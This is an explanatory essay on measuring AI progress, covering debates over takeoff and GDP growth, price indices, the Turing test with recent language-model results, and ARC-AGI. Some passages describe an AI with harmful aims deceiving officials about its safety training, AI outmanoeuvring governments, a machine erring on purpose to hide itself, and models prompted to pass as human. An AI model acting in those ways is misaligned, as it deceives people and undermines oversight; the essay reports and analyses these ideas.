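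Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of better AI, but they may require different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Suppose AI that can run factories and warehouses arrives in 2030, and companies need eight years to install enough of it to affect world output. AI that can outmanoeuvre governments arrives in 2033 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2034 and faster growth in 2038, even though the economically useful AI arrived first. Different numbers could reverse the order. Kokotajlo thinks that anyone who expects the two dates to be close together has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

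He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first:

- New abilities tend to appear in expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run might be worth having as the secret adviser to a political faction, but it can't replace shop assistants.
- Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established companies. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
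- An AI with harmful aims may not have to conquer anything. It may be enough to persuade officials that its safety training worked and that the critics are paranoid.
- Rival powers might keep their best AI for themselves, so that little of it reaches the market.
- People could cause a catastrophe with AI tools, or use them for propaganda that makes sensible decisions about AI much harder.

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and their dominance was already hard to reverse, but world output was apparently still on its old trend. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850.

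Some readers thought this history was wrong. One replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year for centuries, a rate that doubles a population in 500 years. If the world had kept up that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, its population would have grown about 4,000-fold, while common estimates are nearer 50-fold. So someone watching the leading countries might have noticed the change in time. Kokotajlo agreed that leading countries are a better guide than the world total, and that the precedent was weaker than he had thought. He still maintained that Europe's position was secure before the acceleration became obvious.

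Another reader strengthened his case by pointing out that technologies with many uses, such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo, can reduce output at first because companies have to reorganise to use them.

Kokotajlo also rejects Christiano's test of takeoff. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that small failures give warning before large ones, the important AI systems differ from one another, people take the risk seriously, many projects share the lead, and the world is already changing in strange and rapid ways. All of this could happen while growth is still 3%, if companies take years to deploy what they have invented. Output could also pass Christiano's test without this happening, if a government secretly builds one very expensive system that gains control early and transforms the economy only gradually. Two people could never settle a bet with Kokotajlo's definition.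 He accepts this disadvantage, and would rather work on making the right idea precise than use a precise substitute.

In a later review of the post, Kokotajlo stood by it and said he referred to it constantly. He had discussed it with Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano argued that companies can develop and release AI products much faster than earlier products, so each generation could affect the economy in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. Kokotajlo was not persuaded, and he complained that few of the many people who shared Christiano's view had tried to defend it.

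The disagreement is mostly about delays. Christiano's reply is persuasive for software, which a company can release to all its customers in a day. It is less persuasive for housing, medicine and manufacturing, where somebody has to build things or get permission. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* makes the point about permission. It also asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, which GDP would not have done.

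Kokotajlo argues more convincingly that growth is a noisy signal of AI progress than that the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates. If growth is noisy in this way, only fast growth would be strong evidence about AI progress. Hardly anything except AI could raise world growth to 10% within a few years. Growth of 3% is weak evidence that advanced AI is far off, because in many of Kokotajlo's scenarios growth is still 3% when the point of no return arrives.

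### Growth depends on prices

Even if AI spread instantly, the growth rate would depend on how statisticians combine different goods into one total. Consider an economy that produces only food and computing. It makes 90 units of food at $1 each, before and after a technical breakthrough. Computing goes from 1 unit at $10 to 1,000 units at one cent. People spend $90 on food and $10 on computing in both periods, so total spending does not change at all. To measure real growth, a statistician values both periods' output at the same prices, and has to choose which:

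| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old (computing at $10) | $90 + $10 = $100 | $90 + $10,000 = $10,090 | 101-fold |
| New (computing at $0.01) | $90 + $0.01 = $90.01 | $90 + $10 = $100 | 11% |

Both calculations are correct. The extra computing is worth about $10,000 at old prices but only about $10 at new prices, because a unit that once cost $10 now costs a cent.

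John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment theory, argues in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, such as housing, because it uses recent prices. He uses this to explain why America's real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though the price of a transistor had fallen by a factor of at least a trillion. His laptop and smartphone would have cost many times an average person's yearly income in 1960, if anyone could have built them. If he is right, a smooth GDP curve is almost no evidence about whether AI will progress smoothly. Even after a huge jump, something would remain expensive (Wentworth suggests paintings by the old masters), and it would dominate the total.

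The official method is less extreme than this. Commenters on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* pointed out that the United States switched to "chaining" in 1996, partly because computer prices had fallen, and that most rich countries now use it. Statisticians compare each year only with the next, calculate growth at both years' prices, average the two results, and compound the yearly growth rates. Suppose the change in the example takes ten years, and each year the quantity of computing doubles and its price halves. Output then grows each year by 10% at the earlier prices and 5.3% at the later ones, or about 7.6% on average. Over the decade it slightly more than doubles.

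So the same events can appear as growth of 11%, a doubling, or a 101-fold increase. One of the commenters defended the doubling. The price of a good roughly reflects what a little more of it is worth to people, so growth weighted by spending tracks their gains over short periods. If people always spend a tenth of their money on computing, this measure can track their gains over long periods too. With those preferences, a thousandfold increase in computing is worth as much as twice as much of everything. Additional computing can be worth less because the first computers already handled important work such as planning moon missions and running banks, while the latest billion transistors may only sharpen the picture in a video game.

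Wentworth mentions chaining and thinks it barely changes his conclusion about long periods. But a large jump in AI would probably show up in chained figures for at least a few years. If the goods that became a thousand times more abundant had made up half of all spending and kept that share, chained output would have risen about 32-fold. The size of the rise therefore depends heavily on whether people keep spending money on the things that AI makes cheap.

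### Slower growth in a richer world

The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks that people will often move their spending elsewhere. Chained growth is approximately

growth = Σ (share of spending on each good × growth in its quantity)

Suppose people have only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. Once quartets take 40% of spending, real growth is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. As people get used to plentiful food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and growth falls towards 1%. Yet they have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and the music as well.

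If the quartets then disappeared, measured output would fall even further. People would have the same food as in a world that never had quartets, but a lower real GDP, because the figure depends on the route the economy took. Economists who study price indices have long known this. The problem would go away if everyone had the same tastes and richer people bought more of everything in the same proportions, but a billionaire spends a far smaller share of his money on food than a starving man does.

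Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to which countries are better off at a given time, and to whether a country is better off than it was a century ago. Jones and Klenow found a 0.98 correlation between GDP and welfare across countries, which is evidence that GDP works for comparing countries, but not that it can rank possible futures. Trammell thinks that if we knew only which of two possible versions of 2046 had the higher growth rate, we would often have reason to hope for the other one.

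The usual argument for explosive growth in an economy where machines do everything is that robots can build more robots. If each robot can make two robots' worth of goods a year, and people set aside half of this output to build more robots, the number of robots doubles every year, and so does output. Better robots would make growth faster still. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, surveyed economists' models and found that AI typically speeds up growth when it substitutes for workers, and speeds it up further when it also does research.

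Trammell considers the robot argument powerful, but it assumes that people keep buying the same mix of goods. Robots would also invent new goods, some of which would be scarce at first and slow to multiply, and people would spend their money on those. Readers can already get unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, for example, but they spend their money on new books. Even if machines come to do everything, Trammell sees about a one in four chance that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, which is roughly Cotra's threshold. He admits these numbers are very imprecise.

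Growth could also stay low because machines can't yet do everything. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation speeds up growth only slowly because of "weak links", tasks that still need people and that other tasks can't easily replace. If a machine instantly does nine hours of a ten-hour job, a worker can finish at most ten jobs in the time one used to take. Low growth would then correctly indicate that human work is still holding the economy back. But growth can also be low in Trammell's case, where human work no longer matters, so the growth rate alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

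Valuing everything at old prices would not solve the problem. Trammell points out that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at the old price of juice would be astronomical, but people would mostly just have free orange juice. He suggests using different measures for different questions, such as energy use to measure how fast humanity is using up natural resources. Real growth might still be a decent guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to what they spend money on.

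### The case for growth, and the readings so far

One great advantage of economic growth over an AI company's own tests is that the company can't easily influence growth. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, or announce AGI, but to raise world growth to 10% it would have to help create trillions of dollars of additional output. Some governments exaggerate their GDP, but they don't do it to make AI models look more capable.

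Growth also depends on what people do with AI. GDPval, an OpenAI test built from samples of professional work, can show that a model writes a good report, but not that an employer wanted the report, trusted it and got more done as a result. Growth would eventually reflect all of this, at least where someone pays. But much chatbot use is free, and GDP leaves out most of its value to users.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve American indicators that should move if AI were causing explosive growth. The project, also called the Takeoff Tracker, builds on a list that the economist William Nordhaus drew up in 2021, when he concluded that such growth was not near. Its readings in June 2026 were:

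| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Share of income going to owners of capital; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing and communications equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output; labour productivity; total factor productivity; real interest rates; energy consumption; two measures of how much of the price of goods goes to capital along the whole supply chain |

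The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". For each indicator, the researchers use data up to 2019 to estimate how much it normally fluctuates, then ask whether recent values are unusually high compared with its fitted level in 2010. A value in the top 20% of what they would expect counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5% as strong. Two indicators reached the strong category, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because both were already rising before 2010 and have continued to rise. The lab chose this method deliberately because it regards a persistent trend as evidence too, but the trend began long before language models. One would also expect two or three of twelve unchanged indicators to reach at least the mild category by chance.

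The readings do show investment in AI separately from its results. Computing equipment and software make up a growing share of what businesses own, while productivity has stayed near its recent levels. If AI is helping people produce more with the same resources, one would expect to see it in total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional workers and equipment don't explain.

Estimates of AI's share of growth often mix the two. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Those categories include many things besides AI, and growth was weak in that half-year, which makes any one category's share look large. Furman's figure also measures what companies spent on equipment and software, which is weak evidence of what they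 achieved with them.

If a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so the project adds $4 billion to GDP. If the company builds an identical one the following year, it adds another $4 billion to that year's GDP but nothing to growth. If it then stops building, growth falls, even if its models improve and more people use them. Growth is useful as a measure of AI progress mainly because it depends on people using AI, but growth from building data centres reflects what investors expect from AI.

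Productivity would be better evidence, but it may arrive late for the reasons Kokotajlo gives, and the official figures have the same problem with new goods. Some indicators in the tracker, which Trammell also works on, avoid part of this problem. One estimates the share of spending on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines made electronics, and the machines that make them, without human labour, the share would be 100%. High profits for chipmakers could also raise it without any automation. In June 2026 the share was flat or falling slightly.

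## The Turing test as a sign and as a definition of thinking

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed using a machine's conversation to judge whether it can think. Like Cotra, who used a growth rate, he wanted a criterion that didn't depend on the machine's inner workings. His proposal, now called the Turing test, was for decades the best-known measure of AI.

### The imitation game

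Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, begins with the question "Can machines think?" and replaces it with a question about a game. He thought it absurd to answer the original question by opinion poll, as one could if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "think". In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will misidentify the players as often as before. On the usual reading, the machine should pretend to be a human being, not a woman in particular.

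Typing hides the players' looks and voices, but the interrogator can ask about almost anything people do. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the answer is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect answers would give it away.

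Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. The machine would therefore fool interrogators at least 30% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, points out that these numbers belong only to the forecast, though some people have treated them as the pass mark. The test itself has no fixed length, and its standard is how often the man fools the interrogator in the original game.

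### How a criterion became a definition

In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy called Turing's proposal an "interesting definition" of thinking. Under this definition, a machine can think if it answers questions well enough to deceive a person for a reasonable time. In his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes similar descriptions by three later writers and argues that they misread Turing. Turing offered a "criterion" for thinking, and said in a 1952 discussion that he did not want to define thinking.

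Copeland's best evidence is Turing's reply to the complaint that the game is unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a machine would fail at once, because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but lose the game because people think very differently. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that if a machine does play well, "we need not be troubled by this objection". So a machine that passes counts as thinking, but one that fails may be thinking too. Copeland compares this to breathing unaided, which shows that someone is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is also alive.

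Turing therefore treated good conversation as a consequence of thinking, not its definition. This distinction matters for the standard objection to the test. Shannon and McCarthy imagined a machine that stores a prepared reply for every possible course of the conversation and just looks up the next one. It would pass the test without thinking. The philosopher Ned Block, who published a version of the objection in 1981, said such a machine had "all of the intelligence of a toaster".

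If the Turing test is a definition of thinking, one conceivable counterexample refutes it. But if Turing meant only that whatever passes in the actual world does think, somebody must be able to build the lookup table for it to count as a counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott calculated that the number of entries in a table for a conversation of 50 exchanges would have more than 22,000 digits. By comparison, the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

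That rules out the table, but there may be other ways to hold a conversation without thinking. The encyclopedia accepts this and prefers to treat a pass as making it more likely that a machine thinks. How much more likely depends on the length and number of the games and the skill of the interrogators. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay in which Pinker, a psychologist, complains that Turing replaced intelligence with the problem of fooling an observer, and that the result was 70 years of "unhelpful reminders of how easy it is to fool an observer".

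### The inspector and the rat-tracker

How much a pass raises the probability that a machine thinks also depends on how often machines that don't think would pass. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this rate would change once people started building machines to pass the test.

He imagines a school inspector who questions a class of 14-year-olds. They compare factions of the French Revolution, answer quickly about prime numbers and play pieces from *The Magic Flute*. The inspector is impressed until she learns that the head teacher had expected her questions and that the pupils have spent three years studying only eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart operas. Their answers are as good as before, and the pupils clearly have some ability, but she can no longer infer that they have a good all-round education.

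Armstrong imagines a world in which nobody has heard of the Turing test. Someone builds an AI to track rats across a city, tries the test on it and is astonished when it passes. Armstrong would conclude that the AI is very likely intelligent, because it's hard to see how else a rat-tracker would have learned to converse. In our world nearly everyone has heard of the test, so he expected the first machines that passed to have been designed to pass. With enough data and clever statistics, someone might build a "super-chatterbot" that talked almost perfectly but could do nothing else, so that if asked for a plan, it would produce one that sounded good but failed.

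Identical transcripts from the rat-tracker and the chatterbot would be strong evidence of the rat-tracker's intelligence but weak evidence of the chatterbot's. When readers pressed him, Armstrong gave a second pair of cases. Suppose engineers copy a person's brain into software, and the copy converses normally. A badly flawed copy probably couldn't do that, so the copy is probably accurate and has the original's mental abilities. There is no such assurance for a new system that processes masses of text in order to pass the test, because its designers aimed only at the conversation.

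Some readers thought the inspector was a bad comparison. A school can prepare for her because she asks much the same questions every time, but nobody can prepare for every conversation with Turing's interrogator, who can ask anything and follow up a suspicious answer. Turing himself compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks whether a sonnet could compare someone to a winter's day instead of a summer's day, and then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. One reader argued that a program would need human intelligence to fake answers to enough such questions.

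Another reader replied that Turing meant the test as an assertion of materialism, not as a way to detect a hidden property. On this view, it was aimed at people who think a machine could behave just like a person and still lack some inner ingredient. Turing's paper partly supports this. He calls the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and remarks that people politely assume that other people think. Armstrong answered that this was a point about how people use the test, not about how good it is. His answer works well for abilities. The pupils' knowledge of geography isn't mysteriously hidden, since the inspector could check it by asking more questions. His answer works less well for consciousness, which he also wanted the test to show, because it's unclear what further question would settle whether a machine is conscious.

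### Tests outside the machine's speciality

Armstrong tried to repair the test in a follow-up, *General intelligence test*. He suspected that ordinary conversations were less varied than they looked, especially since the internet supplies millions of new examples every hour. Because no algorithm can do well in every possible environment, he defined a general intelligence as one that doesn't perform stupidly in a new environment, or has "no domains of stupidity". An examiner should therefore choose tasks outside the machine's speciality and keep them secret. For example, a chatbot might have to do calculus, and a calculus program might have to compose music.

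Readers objected that people also do badly in unfamiliar settings, for example when looking for a typo in a web page's code, and that Armstrong hadn't defined "stupidly". Others thought that an interrogator could already raise practical problems in conversation. Armstrong replied that describing an action is often much easier than performing it, and suggested sending the machine a video and asking it to identify the puppy. But a designer could add a separate puppy-recogniser, so the examiner would again need to know how the machine acquired its skill. Armstrong conceded that his criteria were unfair to machines, and that he couldn't think of a test that would reliably accept the intelligent ones and reject the others. François Chollet later tried to account for preparation more exactly by defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

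Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that a definition of intelligence should separate form from function, and that the Turing test doesn't. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing this doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. An aeroplane would also fail a test that required it to be indistinguishable from a bird, because it has no feathers and doesn't flap, though it needs neither to cross the Atlantic.

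He had several other requirements:

- The definition should give a quantity, as aerodynamics does for lift, and not just a yes or no.
- It should not take humans as its standard. He compares IQ tests to a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon.
- It should apply to systems with different goals, and let an observer recognise intelligence without assuming in advance what the system wants.
- It should give credit for creative shortcuts that the rules of a game would forbid.
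- It should give a high rating to something that could build a shell around a star to collect its energy, and a low one to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon.

His own proposal was "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to reach rare, desirable outcomes in many fields with limited resources. If only one in 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes (about one in a trillion) is as good as the one a system achieves, the system scores 40 bits.

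A reader tested Yudkowsky's measure on the task of outputting ten million identical binary digits. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible sequences qualify, so the task scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. Filling the same space with a pleasant song is much harder but scores fewer bits, because many more sequences qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the short solution at once, and that a system trying sequences at random would find it harder than the song. But he admitted that nobody can calculate this quantity for a real problem. Turing's game is much easier to run, but it tests only for intelligence that can pass as human.

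### Programs built to win

For decades, entrants in Turing tests did what Armstrong expected. In 1990 Hugh Loebner established an annual competition for programs that mimic human conversation, according to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). Leading researchers called the contest an embarrassment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that entrants designed their programs solely to win the small prize for the year's best competitor, and that fairly simple questions exposed all of the programs.

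In 2014 claims spread that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had fooled 33% of the judges in a competition. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could blame its strange answers on his age or his English. People who said it had passed were treating Turing's prediction, that an average interrogator would be wrong 30% of the time, as the pass mark, and the trial was too small to show even that. A program called PC Therapist had fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot did even better in 2011, also in small trials.

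### Language models take the test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran larger tests with language models. They started with a simpler game, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that GPT-4, with the best of their prompts, passed as human in 49.7% of games on a public website. Real people passed in only 66%, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that rearranges the user's words by simple rules, passed in 22%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people in a controlled version of the game.

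An interrogator with only one partner has to compare it with an imagined human, and these interrogators judged about a third of the real humans to be machines. Jones and Bergen (2026), who released their first results in 2025, therefore returned to Turing's three players in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site for paid research participants. In each round, an interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

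All the language models received a prompt telling them to convince the interrogator they were human, along with the participants' instructions and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B also received a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
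| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator guessing at random would judge the machine to be the human 50% of the time. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human almost three times in four. Without it, both newer models fell short of 50% but beat the 30% in Turing's prediction. ELIZA came very close to 30% among the Prolific participants, which shows that the Goostman result meant little.

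Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%, which is easier to achieve with few games. By that standard, even the models without a persona passed among Prolific participants, where each played only about 70 games. GPT-4.5 with the persona would pass even under a stricter standard, because its rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can write essays and computer programs and ELIZA can't. We can evidently infer very little from a low score about what a machine can do, which fits Turing's view that a machine could think without passing the test.

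The interrogators had the freedom that Armstrong's critics relied on, but they used it mostly for small talk, which came up in 61% of games. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style.

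### Longer games and other judges

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that five minutes may be too short, and cites ten trials by Temtsin and colleagues in which interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 nine times. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, with nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, and interrogators still did no better than chance against it. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that models also sometimes passed for human in group discussions between 17 people and 19 models.

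But the result depends on who is judging. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiment to automatic judges. The human interrogators had been right 69% of the time against machines without a persona and 40% against machines with one. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% and 59% of the time in the same two cases. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89% of the time overall, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. It did badly only against ELIZA, whose text is nothing like a language model's. The conversations therefore contained signs of a machine that the interrogators missed.

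### Was Armstrong right?

Armstrong wrongly predicted that the first machines to pass the Turing test would be dedicated systems. Dedicated systems competed for the Loebner Prize and never came close to passing. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa are general-purpose models that can do far more than chat. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that AI can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can.

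But language models aren't much like the rat-tracker either. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote, so the training directly rewards continuing a text as a person would. It isn't astonishing that the model can then imitate human conversation. A pass by a language model is therefore weaker evidence of thinking than a pass by the rat-tracker would be, even though nobody trained the language model for the test.

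The persona prompt was also optimised for the test. Before the main experiment, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models, and picked the persona and the two models that did best. The persona then doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human. This was closer to telling already capable models what would convince the judges than to training them only for the test. Bergen interprets the result to mean that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

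A newer model seems to have managed that part too. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment as the human participants and let it write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They expected the judges to identify the model because the games had no time limit and were in Finnish, while most of its training text was presumably in other languages. In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. That is too few games to rule out a moderate ability to spot the machine.

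Many of the Finnish judges took colloquial language as a sign that they were talking to a human, and those who judged by language were wrong more often than right. Slang had presumably been a good sign when chatbots wrote only formal Finnish. Specialist questions may still help judges tell humans from machines. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

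Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test shows whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and Bergen says that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness". If the test is meant to measure how easily a machine could deceive strangers online, the persona prompt is not a flaw, since a fraudster would write one too.

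## Chess, ARC-AGI and tests built from a definition of intelligence

Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so unlike Turing's imitation game, it needs no interrogator to judge it. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", a line Callum Hackett quotes in *The biggest mistake in AI research*. Fifteen years later Newell still expected chess to involve planning, complex perception and several kinds of learning.

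In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched through sequences of possible moves and replies, scored the positions they led to, and chose the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Chollet (2019) writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers had learned how to build a chess machine but had learned little, if anything, about human thought.

Newell was right about people, for whom skill at chess is good evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that also help with learning other things. But a programmer can give a machine the same skill without giving it those abilities. AI researchers sometimes complain that critics declare that a task doesn't require thinking as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet replies that the intelligence was in the people who wrote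 the chess program.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet, then at Google, argued that developers can give a system skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM did, or by training the system on practically unlimited data. OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, though it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

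Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Roughly, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected value of *G* / (*P* + *E*)]

The value of each task is a subjective choice, so intelligence can only be defined over some range of tasks. The other three quantities depend on the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

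- *P*, the system's priors, is the share of those bits that the system already contains before it practises.
- *E*, its experience, is the relevant new information it receives during practice, as a fraction of the same 1,000 bits. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again, so *E* can exceed 1.
- *G*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the bits still missing if one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. It is high when the real task differs a lot from the practice.

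Here are three hypothetical systems that reach the same skill:

| System | *P* | *E* | *G* | *G* / (*P* + *E*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick learner | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deep Blue resembles the program in the last row. A model trained on millions of similar puzzles before the test also starts with a high *P* and a low *G*, so its skill counts little toward its intelligence.

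Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. In practice, Chollet proposes choosing tasks for which preparation is impossible. A good test should measure "developer-aware generalisation", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Using questions the system hasn't seen is not enough. In the 1960s a researcher called Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in IQ tests, but he knew the type of question and had worked out the method himself.

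### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), originally had 1,000 puzzles, of which he kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Here is a simplified version of one that Hackett describes, with P for pink, Y for yellow and dots for empty cells:

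```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

P P .     P P .      . P .     Y P .      P . . . .
P . .  →  P Y .      P P .  →  P P .      P P . . .  →  ?
. . .     . . .      . . .     . . .      . . . P P

. . . . P
```

The first example fits several rules, such as "put a yellow cell to the right of the lowest pink cell". The second example doesn't fit that rule, because its yellow cell is in the top left corner. Adding a yellow cell wherever it would complete a two-by-two square fits both examples. In the test grid, that means adding one yellow cell at the top, second from the left, and one at the bottom, fourth from the left. The solver gets credit only if the whole grid is correct.

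Solving ARC-AGI puzzles takes no language or schooling. Chollet wanted them to rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or early childhood: that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of counting and geometry. Two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

His list of the test's weaknesses includes one headed "Test validity is not established", because nobody had checked whether ARC scores predicted anything else. Another is that the puzzles might overlap so much that an unintelligent shortcut could solve them. He speculated that a machine with human-level scores could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a few demonstrations, but warned that this hope might fail just as Newell's had.

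### From 20% to 91%

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models grew enormously over the next four years, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models that answer without long reasoning still do badly even on this first version.

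Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in 2024, with a grand prize for a score of 85%. That year's winners, a team called the ARChitects, reached 53.5%. They took a language model, cut its vocabulary to little more than it needed for grids, and trained it on many synthetic puzzles. They then used a method called test-time training, in which they made many variants of each test puzzle's examples and trained the model again on those. For instance, if a puzzle's rule still works when the grids are rotated or reflected, three examples become 24. After the model answered, they discarded that version of it and started afresh with the next puzzle.

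In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 87.5% on a separate set of 100 puzzles. Hackett gives the price as $456,000, or $4,560 per puzzle. This was the retail price, so OpenAI's own cost may have been different. Hackett also compares the amount of text o3 produced for each puzzle to 55 Bibles. Models as large as o3 were not eligible for the prize.

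The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format was the same, but solvers had to combine several rules or apply them in sequence, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, NVARC from Nvidia, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and used synthetic puzzles heavily. The ARChitects came second with 16.5%, using a new model.

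Commercial models scored higher but cost more to run. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq added software that repeatedly checked and revised the model's answers, which raised the score to 54% but made each puzzle 38 times as expensive, at $31.

The 2026 competition ended this version of the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so none of these teams could use as much computing as o3 did.

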